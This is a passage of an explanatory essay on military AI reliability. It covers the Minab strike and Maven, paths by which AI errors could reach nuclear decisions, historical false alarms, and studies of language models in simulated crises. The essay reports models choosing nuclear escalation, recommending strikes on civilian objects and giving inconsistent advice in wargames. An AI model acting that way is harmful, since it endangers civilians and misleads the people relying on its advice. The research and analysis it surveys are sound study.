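Others think the attention to AI distracts from ordinary negligence. Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* summarises an essay emphasising that nobody had updated the DIA database. Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the military had neglected targeting as a career for two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. The United States made a similar mistake in 1999, long before Maven, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map.

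The choice of explanation affects who might face punishment. Calling the strike an AI error could help the people who had a duty to check the record avoid blame. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the findings show a violation of the laws of war that was not "a blameless mistake". Just Security doubts that prosecutors could prove a war crime, which generally requires intent, but thinks a court-martial could try an identifiable officer for dereliction of duty. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

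The three explanations overlap more than the dispute among their supporters suggests. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error". Outdated records can exist without AI, but a military that strikes ten times as many targets in a day without checking its records any better will act on ten times as many outdated ones.

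Whether a slower campaign would have spared the school depends on how highly planners ranked the compound, and nobody has published that ranking. At the pace CSIS attributes to the period before Maven, the United States could have struck about 100 targets on the first day. If the compound was among the top 100, the United States would still have struck it that day, based on the same incorrect record. If it ranked 700th, the strike would have come about a week later, and someone might have checked a newer image in that time.

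### What Palantir changed afterwards

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Palantir had added functions to Maven after the strike. According to Erfan, these functions re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Erfan still considers the update a fix for exactly the gap that investigators described.

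The update suggests that on February 28 Maven either lacked this check or performed it less well, which fits the reports that it had not flagged the old record. It does not prove that Maven caused the strike, just as American courts generally refuse to treat repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence. The update also suggests that developers could build such a check within months. The customer may be as responsible as Palantir for not having one earlier, since Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm.

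Palantir describes software that is supposed to catch people's mistakes, whereas officials usually defend decision support by saying that a person will catch the software's mistakes. Checking people's work is a safer job for an unreliable tool. Suppose five of 1,000 listed sites have become schools or clinics, and the new check finds four of them but also raises 50 false alarms. At half an hour each, analysts could investigate all 54 alerts in 27 hours and prevent four mistaken strikes.

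The fifth site would then be on a list that both people and software had cleared, so officers might be even less likely to question it. The check also depends on the data Maven can access. It could not have found the 2019 note while it remained in an unconnected tool, although it might have detected the playground in a satellite image. Some targeting experts also want software to compare target records with public services such as Google Maps. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published figures on how many bad records the new functions catch.

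### Minab as evidence about reliability

The Minab strike is poor evidence that AI is inaccurate, whether through brittleness or hallucination. Nothing made public suggests that an image detector mistook the school for a barracks or that a language model invented a reason to attack it. A more accurate detector could have corrected the DIA's label only if someone had used it to check the site.

The Minab strike is better evidence for the critics' premises about trust and speed, if Bloomberg's and CNN's sources described the inquiry correctly. According to those sources, staff relied on Maven to detect a problem that it failed to detect, and commanders in a hurry passed over warnings that the data was old. But using Maven did not require commanders to attack so many sites on the first day, or to do so before analysts had updated the records.

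The Minab strike, like the case of the Chinese ship, is not enough to establish an error rate. It doesn't show how often errors occurred among the 1,000 or more targets that day, or whether Maven prevented other mistakes, for example by helping an analyst notice civilians near a different target.

The unpublished report could settle several open questions about Maven's role. Investigators may know whether Maven's ranking moved the compound onto the first day's list or planners had already put it there. They may also know what the officers who approved the strike saw on their screens, including any warning about the age of the record, and how long they spent on it.

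## How could unreliable AI affect a nuclear decision that humans still make?

Even if a president keeps sole authority to order a nuclear launch, AI could mislead them, because it would have helped collect and interpret the information used to make the decision. In Minab, people apparently approved the strike, but they relied on a record that was years out of date. A president would depend even more on other people's summaries, and might have only minutes to question them.

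Jack Shanahan, the retired general who set up Project Maven, thinks governments neglect this danger. He argues that the gravest risk, automating the authority to launch, is well understood and relatively easy to prohibit, and leaders have begun to promise that humans will decide. He worries more that AI elsewhere in the armed forces will create "false confidence" in what leaders are told. A president who hears that one blurred picture may show missile launchers moving can allow for doubt. Without anyone lying, the same finding could reach the president as a flat statement that launchers are moving, with no sign of that doubt.

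### Four ways an error could reach a leader

Shanahan describes four ways unreliable AI could affect a nuclear decision that humans still make. The first is cascading errors, in which one program's mistake becomes another program's input and does more damage at each step. An enemy could start a cascade deliberately, for example with doctored data or a faked recording of a general. Armies normally look for such problems in tests, but Shanahan says no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

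AI in conventional military systems can also influence a nuclear decision. Maven's image recognition is not part of nuclear command, but if it reports enemy launchers leaving their base, that may affect how leaders interpret other information, perhaps without their knowing that AI produced the report. The New Republic's June 2026 article *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes a growing role for AI in "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop missiles before they take off through cyber attacks, sabotage or air strikes. Errors would be especially hard to catch there because radar can contradict a false satellite report of a launch within minutes, but it can't check a prediction about a launch that hasn't happened yet.

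Shanahan considers language models a more immediate nuclear risk than people assume. An analyst might use one for a report on an unrelated subject, and nuclear planners might later draw on that report without knowing how it was written. The report on the Chinese ship, which led to aircraft being launched, spread in much the same way. Language models also have little data on nuclear decisions to learn from, because countries have used nuclear weapons in war only twice and have seriously considered it in relatively few crises.

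The last of the four is AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions with little or no supervision. Shanahan expects it to be much harder to enforce what an agent must not do than to direct it towards a task. He wrote in 2025 that armed forces were highly likely to adopt agents eventually. Less than a year later, Tucker (2026) covered one such tool for conventional targeting in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

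No public case shows AI misleading a leader about a nuclear attack, so Shanahan is warning about what could happen. He also concedes that some of the effects might not differ much from those before AI. Leaders have always received bad intelligence, and people have always dropped caveats when shortening reports. AI adds steps where this can happen, and at some of them no person reads the original evidence.

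### One error from sensor to president

A hypothetical example shows how the four can combine. Two nuclear powers are fighting a limited conventional war. A satellite photographs six long trucks leaving an army depot in the rain. They carry parts for temporary bridges, but a detector trained mostly on dry-weather pictures labels them mobile missile launchers. Another program finds a burst of coded radio traffic nearby and attributes it to the trucks. An AI agent monitoring the enemy's nuclear forces then orders pictures of two similar depots, where the detector makes the same mistake.

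An intelligence analyst uses a language model to summarise the morning's reports. The summary it produces includes the claim that multiple sources indicate a dispersal of nuclear missile units, but omits that it was raining and the detector's confidence score. The officers who watch for missile attacks read the summary and become more alert. That evening a satellite detects a brief flash of heat. They would normally suspect a fire or a faulty sensor, but now they rate the warning as credible. The president hears that the enemy has dispersed its missiles and may have fired one, and that several sources agree.

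The agreement between sources creates false confidence, because all three sightings depend on one detector making the same mistake about the same kind of truck. They confirm each other no better than several sensors fooled by one decoy.

No machine in this story has authority to launch, so nobody has broken a promise to keep humans in control. People could still have stopped the error by opening the original pictures or asking whether the three sightings came from one program. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. With that disclosure, the warning officers would have known to treat the summary with care, but not that the trucks were carrying bridges.

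### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Warning systems gave false alarms long before modern AI. On November 9, 1979, a large Soviet missile attack appeared on screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon, and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning computers. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

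Before dawn on June 3, 1980, Strategic Air Command's displays again showed missiles on their way. The numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers saw that the counts made no sense and that the sensors were detecting no missiles. The cause was a faulty computer chip, which reportedly cost 46 cents, in a device that sent messages between command posts. The messages normally reported zero missiles, but the chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. The same fault set off another alert three days later, before engineers had traced it.

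In the most famous case, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty on September 26, 1983, at the command centre for Oko, a new network of satellites that watched American missile fields. The system reported one launch and then four more, and rated the reliability of its warning as "highest". The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm because he doubted the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He later said he had put the odds that the warning was real at about fifty-fifty. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

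Each false alarm had a different cause: mishandled training data, a faulty chip, and a sensor that misread sunlight. In the two American cases, people stopped the alarm by checking a source that did not share the fault. Petrov had less to go on. Soviet radar could not have detected missiles for several minutes, so the lack of radar detections at first meant little. He relied on what he knew about his equipment and about how wars might start.

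An analysis from the US Defense Department's Irregular Warfare Center argues that AI would make Petrov's choice harder. Petrov understood how the satellites worked and knew that they could fail. An official whose deep-learning system puts the probability of a launch at 94% has no way to reconstruct how the system calculated that figure. Lin (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that programmers write conventional software as explicit instructions, so an engineer can in principle follow the path from input to output. A machine-learning system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, which people generally cannot turn into rules they understand.

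This difference matters more for repairing a system than for stopping an alarm in progress. The 1980 computers were conventional, yet the officers on duty could not have found the bad chip in the minutes they had. Petrov didn't know about the sunlight either. An official who sees the 94% can check whether any other sensor has detected a missile, as the American officers did. The greater danger is that the official takes the figure literally. Suppose the system's makers trained it on equal numbers of launches and other events, but only one in 1,000 of the events it examines in service is a launch. At a score of 94%, the real probability of a launch would then be about 1.5%.

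People sometimes misinterpret a correct sensor reading. In January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a rocket rising off Norway, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Scientists had launched the rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. A more accurate detector would have reported the same launch. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) warns that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat.

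### Why an alarm would probably be false

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system will give mostly false alarms, just as a good classifier can fill a target list with civilians when combatants are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and a system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days. Over a million days it will give about 1,000 false alarms and one true one, so about 0.1% of alarms will be real. If engineers cut the false alarms tenfold, to about 100, about 1% of alarms will be real.

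The original system gives a false alarm roughly every three years, so its operators get used to them. The better one gives a false alarm once in 27 years, so many officers would never see one in their careers. They would have good reason to trust the system, but 99 in 100 of its alarms would be false. To make an alarm as likely to be true as false, engineers would have to reduce false alarms to one every million days, or about 2,700 years, and no test could confirm that they had succeeded.

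Like a more accurate targeting tool, the better system is still safer unless leaders' trust in it grows faster than its accuracy. It would be more dangerous only if leaders became more than ten times as likely to act on each false alarm, and nobody knows how much their trust would grow.

The one-in-a-million chance of an attack that day is also a guess, and the chance would rise in a crisis. The table shows the results if it is one in 1,000.

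| False alarms | Chance of attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 days | One in a million | 0.1% |
| Once in 10,000 days | One in a million | 1% |
| Once in 1,000 days | One in 1,000 | 50% |
| Once in 10,000 days | One in 1,000 | 91% |

A leader's belief about how likely an attack was before the alarm therefore matters more than a tenfold improvement in the sensors. That belief comes largely from intelligence reports, which analysts have begun to write with language models. In the invented example, the bridge trucks distorted this belief by wrongly convincing the warning officers that the lower half of the table applied, when they were still in the upper half.

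A second sensor makes it much easier to rule out false alarms if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Suppose radar checks every satellite alarm, never misses a real attack, and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. On a day when the chance of attack is one in a million, an alarm from the ordinary satellite system has about a 50% chance of being real once radar confirms it. But if one program interprets both sensors, and a shared flaw makes it wrongly confirm one false alarm in ten, that chance falls to about 1%. A military that merges its sensors into a single picture could lose much of the protection that separate sensors provided in 1979 and 1980, unless operators can still look at each sensor's data separately.

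### Where AI stands in nuclear systems in 2026

AI seems to have a small role in American nuclear systems so far. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, for example on using AI to defend NC3 networks against cyber attack. But Shanahan expects errors to enter through intelligence analysis, among other places, so the Pentagon's focus on non-nuclear uses does not rule out the indirect risks he describes.

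US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, wants to use more AI. In March 2025 its then-commander, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium that the Pentagon was modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and integrating AI and autonomous systems. Correll mentioned these as parts of one large programme, so his remarks don't establish that AI is going into NC3 itself. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes him telling an intelligence conference that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technologies.

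The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from commercial companies, wants software that combines satellite images, live video, radar and classified intelligence reports into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. Proposals are due by September 24, 2026, under a request titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The software must deliver results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. It must produce alerts with confidence scores for people to review, and it must also be able to feed automated command systems directly. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, relates the project to missile defence, where operators must decide quickly which threats to use their scarce interceptors on.

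Although the request does not mention nuclear command, a system like this could easily affect what nuclear commanders see, because the United States uses many of the same satellites and radars for missile defence and for warning of nuclear attack. It is a good example of the adjacent systems Shanahan has in mind.

Some of the requirements would reduce the danger. Companies must make the software's reasoning transparent and record where its data came from, which would help an officer discover that three alerts depend on one picture. They must also give the government documents for evaluating their models and test data. However, they do not have to demonstrate that they can validate the models against realistic test cases, although doing so would set a proposal apart. The Pentagon may still demand such tests before it puts anything into service.

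### The case for using AI in warning systems

Agahi, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, thinks AI could prevent some false alarms. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Operators could then ignore more of the false tracks that sensors produce. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest broken equipment.

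Past false alarms suggest roughly how much such tools might help. Fault detection would probably have caught the bad chip in 1980, because the missile counts fluctuated while the sensors detected nothing. It might have missed the training data in 1979, which was designed to look like an attack. Only a comparison with live sensors would have exposed that error, and officers made that comparison in minutes without AI. In 1983, comparing heat signatures could have helped if the software had been trained on examples of sunlight on high clouds. Otherwise it might have failed just as Oko did, because machine learning is least dependable in unfamiliar conditions.

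These tools can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real missile as a false track. A missed warning matters less to a government that could retaliate with submarines after an attack than to one that must launch its missiles before they are destroyed.

Supporters also hope AI will give leaders more time. At the intelligence conference, Correll said that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them, which gives intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders. If the software notices unusual activity a week early, diplomats can ask about it and analysts can look for an innocent explanation. Faster processing after a launch saves much less time. A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and cutting the analysis from a minute to five seconds adds less than a minute to the time for deciding. Leaders benefit only if they use the extra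 time to check the warning, and a command that wants to "accelerate" decisions may act sooner instead.

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, agrees that humans must never hand over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But he wants the Pentagon to build models of how Chinese leaders think and use them to predict how China would react to American strikes. In his illustration, the United States destroys a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these numbers as one input among others. Peters writes that it is irresponsible not to use such models if they can predict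 better than people.

It is hard to check whether AI models can forecast an adversary's reactions in a nuclear crisis. Testing a forecast of 10% would require many similar crises, to see whether about a tenth of them ended that way. Shanahan points out that there are almost no such cases. Developers could test a model on how China responded to lesser incidents, such as confrontations at sea, but success there would not establish that it could forecast nuclear decisions. Human experts face the same shortage of evidence, so their forecasts may be no better. A model could still be useful if it listed reactions that planners had not considered. Relying on its percentages is riskier, because a commander might accept a 12% chance of nuclear attack as a calculated risk when the true figure could be 2% or 40%.

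Horowitz (2026) argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. States that trust their ability to retaliate seem less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. Horowitz also thinks that automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI. But officers on nuclear warning duty would gain that experience mostly on days without alarms, so they would learn very little about whether to believe one.

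## What do simulated crises show about language models as nuclear advisers?

Because there have been so few real nuclear crises, researchers test language models in simulated ones and record the models' choices. They have found two faults that critics often treat as one. The first is inconsistency, where a model's advice changes though nothing relevant has changed, such as when someone rewords the question or asks it again. The second is a tendency to escalate, where a model regularly recommends more force than the situation calls for.

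Inconsistency is a kind of unreliability that testers can find without knowing the right answer. If a model recommends talks on one attempt and a nuclear threat on the next in the same crisis, at least one answer is probably bad. A bias toward or against force is harder to establish, because people disagree about how forceful a country should be.

The remedies differ too, because asking a model several times and following the majority helps only if most of its answers are sound. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat at random in one answer out of five. An officer who asks five times and follows the majority will get that advice only about 6% of the time. If the model recommends the threat in four answers out of five, the majority will favour it 94% of the time, and the officer may take the agreement as a sign that the advice is sound.

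### The studies of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models by having one at a time play all eight invented countries in a game lasting 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyber attack. The researchers scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

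No model's escalation score fell significantly over the 14 days in any scenario. GPT-3.5 escalated most. In neutral games its average score rose from about 10 to 26, and it made about one nuclear strike per game, out of nearly 600 actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 made none. A higher average score did not always mean more violence, because posturing and non-violent escalation also add to it. In neutral games GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without a single violent action, while Llama-2-Chat averaged only 4.4 but occasionally used nuclear weapons.

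The most extreme results came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback, which teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm. Developers do not normally sell models without this training. About 7% of this version's actions were nuclear, and its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it."

The rising scores suggest that the models tend to escalate. The researchers also found the models unpredictable, because in some games the score jumped by more than half in a single day, with no pattern they could identify.

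*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models and national security experts handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 experts played in 48 teams. In the first of two moves, teams set rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, they chose a response after the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated whole teams playing the same game, with 80 games for each set-up. The game had 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear.

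GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o, the newest of the three, on 9. When the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write out the team's discussion before deciding, the models' choices became more aggressive, which brought them closer to the experts'.

The experts were often aggressive themselves. The table shows how likely each group was to act aggressively in the second move, depending on what it had done in the first.

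| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

The models were somewhat more aggressive, but the gap between GPT-4 and the experts could be due to chance.

In the study, telling the models that all the players were strict pacifists, or that all were aggressive sociopaths, also made no significant difference to their choices, though it should have. This failure is separate from inconsistency or a leaning in the models' choices, and it is a bad sign for proposals to use AI to predict how particular Chinese leaders would react to an American strike.

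In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models a similar Taiwan crisis and asked them to advise the president in their own words. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt, compared every pair, and repeated this 20 times for each model. Their inconsistency score is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. Swapping in synonyms gives a score of about 0.08 and changing the meaning gives about 0.37, so they treated 0.25 or more as a real difference.

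All five models exceeded that level. In one pair of GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, the first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The second advised spending $200 million to speed up automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats. The answers differed in substance, but both also called for talks through the United Nations, and neither was especially warlike. The study is therefore good evidence that the models give inconsistent advice, but not that they tend to escalate.

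Some of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. The researchers set it to zero for four of the models and reworded the prompt 20 ways without changing its meaning. The answers varied much less than when the team had repeated one prompt at the normal temperature of 1, but they still differed in more than wording. An army could lower the temperature, but it could hardly make every officer phrase a question the same way.

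### Two studies from 2025

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that calls to restrict off-the-shelf models are premature, because users can reduce escalation themselves. They reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each change they tested. Lowering the temperature from 1 to almost zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes.

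This is good evidence that the leaning depends on how people set a model up, but it is less reassuring about reliability. The changes added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, and if so few words can halve the score, a carelessly written prompt might raise it just as easily. Even with the changes, the scores rose over the 14 days. The game also did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored well.

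Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because they expected it to escalate faster than the models in the original study. But its average score before any changes was 6.4, lower than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the scores are comparable, the test was easier than they intended.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, examined the choice of targets rather than nuclear advice. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 played out conflicts in three regions across 90 simulations. All three broke the rule against attacking civilian objects, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 chose about 3.5 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and Gemini-2.5 about 0.9. The models' score for accepting civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

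That rise happens over the course of a conflict, so a test with a single question would miss it. People can change in the same way, as Israel's military did when it loosened its limits on civilian deaths after October 7. Drinkall compared the models with one another, so the study does not establish whether human planners would have done better.

### Kenneth Payne's nuclear crises

The result that has alarmed the most people comes from Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on those of the early Cold War. On every turn, each leader announced what it intended to do, then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all.

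Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

The 95% may overstate actual nuclear use. The count seems to include every choice at or above the first nuclear strike on Payne's scale, and two of the higher choices are only threats to destroy cities. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If no one used one later in those three games either, then at least one side used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%.

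The set-up also encouraged escalation. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A threat to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see these values, but they could see from earlier turns what had worked. In one scenario, the models were told that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and that success "requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that followed the briefing would attack. Every game had a winner, even those that ended in attacks on cities, whereas the survivors of a real nuclear war might not think anyone had won.

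The briefings do not fully explain the models' escalation. Nine games had no deadline, and their scenarios did not urge a nuclear strike, yet most of these games seem to have included one. Payne's results are therefore reasonable evidence that these models leaned towards escalation in a contest that rewarded it.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed more between scenarios than any other model's. Without a deadline, it typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against the other models. It won 75% of its games when there was a deadline, typically escalating as far as threatening cities. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of backing down, just before GPT-5.2's choice ended the game in all-out nuclear war.

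This change isn't strictly inconsistent, because a leader who will lose everything on turn 15 has a reason to act before then. The deadline games also had more threatening storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of the two. But users could correct for a model's tendency only if it stayed roughly the same. Testers who had seen GPT-5.2 play only without a deadline would have approved it as cautious, a problem much like the brittleness of image detectors.

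### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The largest study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers wrote 151 scenarios with real countries as the decision-makers. They asked eight American and Chinese models every question five times, shuffling the order of the answers, and collected about 380,000 responses. The researchers work at the think tank CSIS and at Scale AI, which develops language-model tools for the Pentagon.

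Half of the scenarios were crises with five possible answers: not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of responses but recommended threatening to use them much more often. The combined share of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

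A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% it mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Some of that mixing may reflect close decisions between a conventional strike and a nuclear threat. That explanation is much less plausible for the 11% of questions on which a model recommended no escalation in one answer and a nuclear option in another.

DeepSeek and Gemini show why it helps to separate inconsistency from a tendency to recommend nuclear use. DeepSeek gave five matching answers on only 25% of crisis questions, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from questions where it also gave non-nuclear ones, so its high rate of nuclear answers was largely due to inconsistency. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but it also gave five matching answers on 72% of the questions, more than any other model, so asking it again would rarely have changed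 its advice.

The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. This difference may be sensible, since nuclear doctrines vary by country and the models sometimes cited them. Adding one sentence saying that the country's survival was at stake and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share of DeepSeek's responses that chose a nuclear option by 8.3 percentage points. That increase is not clearly an error either, because a threat to survival is relevant to the decision. A study by Touchent, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found a clearer example of error. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

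Part of the gap between Jensen's figure of under 2% and Payne's 95% arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, whereas Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions. If a model chose nuclear use 1.9% of the time, and each decision were independent, about 45% of games of that length would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably reflects Payne's rules, the scenarios and the way each side reacted to the other.

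### How much the games say about real crises

Most of these simulations tested models as leaders, but models are more likely to be used as advisers. A president can reject advice to threaten a nuclear strike, but the advice could still do harm by making an extreme option look normal. None of the studies measured how real decision-makers respond to such advice.

Players may be bolder in a simulation because nobody dies, and that applies to people as well as models. It is therefore fair to compare a model with people playing the same game, but not with President Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Only Lamparth and colleagues made the fair comparison. Their experts were often aggressive too, as were many of the people who played Jacquelyn Schneider's wargame about a cyber weapon. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers, so they can't say whether a nuclear-option rate of 23% is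 high, or whether an expert who faced the same question five times would be more consistent.

Another limit is that the models in the 2024 studies are long out of date, and developers have since replaced the ones that Payne and Jensen tested. Newer models have not been consistently calmer or closer to human judgment. GPT-4 was less violent than GPT-3.5 in Rivera's game, but GPT-4o matched the experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did in Lamparth's. An army would therefore have to test the exact version it planned to use, with its own instructions and documents.

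### What a better study would measure

The most useful experiment would compare the decisions experienced officials make in the same crises with and without a model. Researchers could plant bad advice in some cases and count how often the officials rejected it. Jensen and colleagues also call for studies of people working with models, and for expert answers to their scenarios. Asking those experts the same questions again weeks later would show how consistent people are.

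Such a study should vary irrelevant and relevant details separately. Rewording a report should not change the model's advice, but adding that a second radar detects no missiles should. A model could fail either test, and if the study used a single consistency score, a model would score higher for ignoring the second radar.

The crises should also include some where restraint is right and some where it is a mistake. A model that always backed down would look excellent in Rivera's game but lose every time in Payne's. Disguised versions of real false alarms would be a good start, because historians know that no attack was coming. Few existing games let a model ask for more information, as American officers did in 1979. A better study would record how often a model recommends checking the warning before anything else.

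## Are people more reliable, and does the objection fade as AI improves?

People also kill civilians by mistake when they choose targets without AI. Supporters of military AI therefore want critics to compare the software with real analysts and pilots, who get tired and often see what they expect to see.

### Kunduz and Kabul

In October 2015 a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The charity that ran it, Médecins Sans Frontières, counted 42 dead. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* attributes the attack to misidentification. CNA, a non-profit that does research for the US Navy, argues that armed forces study threats closely but know little about the civilians around them, which can bias staff towards seeing an enemy. It also blames poor deconfliction, the process by which aid groups report their locations so that armies can avoid them.

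On August 29, 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone struck a car because the military believed its driver was an Islamic State suicide bomber. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, including children. The car had reportedly stopped at his organisation's office that day. American analysts had a procedure for checking whether a vehicle visited suspected enemy sites, but none for stops that suggested the driver was harmless. The US Air Force's inspector general concluded that a lack of high-resolution video also contributed to the mistake, according to Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*.

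Such mistakes are common. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) summarises the causes that CNA's researchers found in about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In about half of the incidents in Afghanistan, forces had mistaken civilians for a military target. The US military had assumed that the victims were nearly always bystanders near a real target, so the precautions it took between 2006 and 2008 did little good. Some errors were simple. Soldiers at checkpoints warned drivers with green lasers, some drivers took green to mean "go", and the soldiers fired when those drivers didn't stop.

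These cases show that people are fallible, but they do not establish a human error rate to compare with a machine's. Calculating that rate would require knowing how often people made the right decision in similar circumstances.

### What software could catch

Lewis and Ilachinski propose using AI to warn operators about things they tend to miss:

- people or vehicles that enter the target area after the operator has zoomed in
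- differences between the pictures planners used to estimate civilian harm and newer ones, such as extra cars beside a building
- a swap in which a surveillance team loses a fighter's car and starts following a civilian's
- a red cross or red crescent on a building

The second kind of alert might have helped in Minab. Four years before that strike, Lewis and Ilachinski warned that a target database could be out of date, and gave the example of a warehouse that had become a religious centre. Australia's armed forces have already tested recognition of protective symbols in field experiments.

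There is some evidence that software can detect people whom tired human screeners miss. Katrina Manson told Bateman that in one case before Project Maven, five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. When the military tested the software, it began to detect people whom human screeners had not seen. She didn't say how many it found or how many false alarms came with them. Detecting more people also doesn't protect them unless someone then identifies them, which may not have happened with the vehicle that Maven spotted in Barisha.

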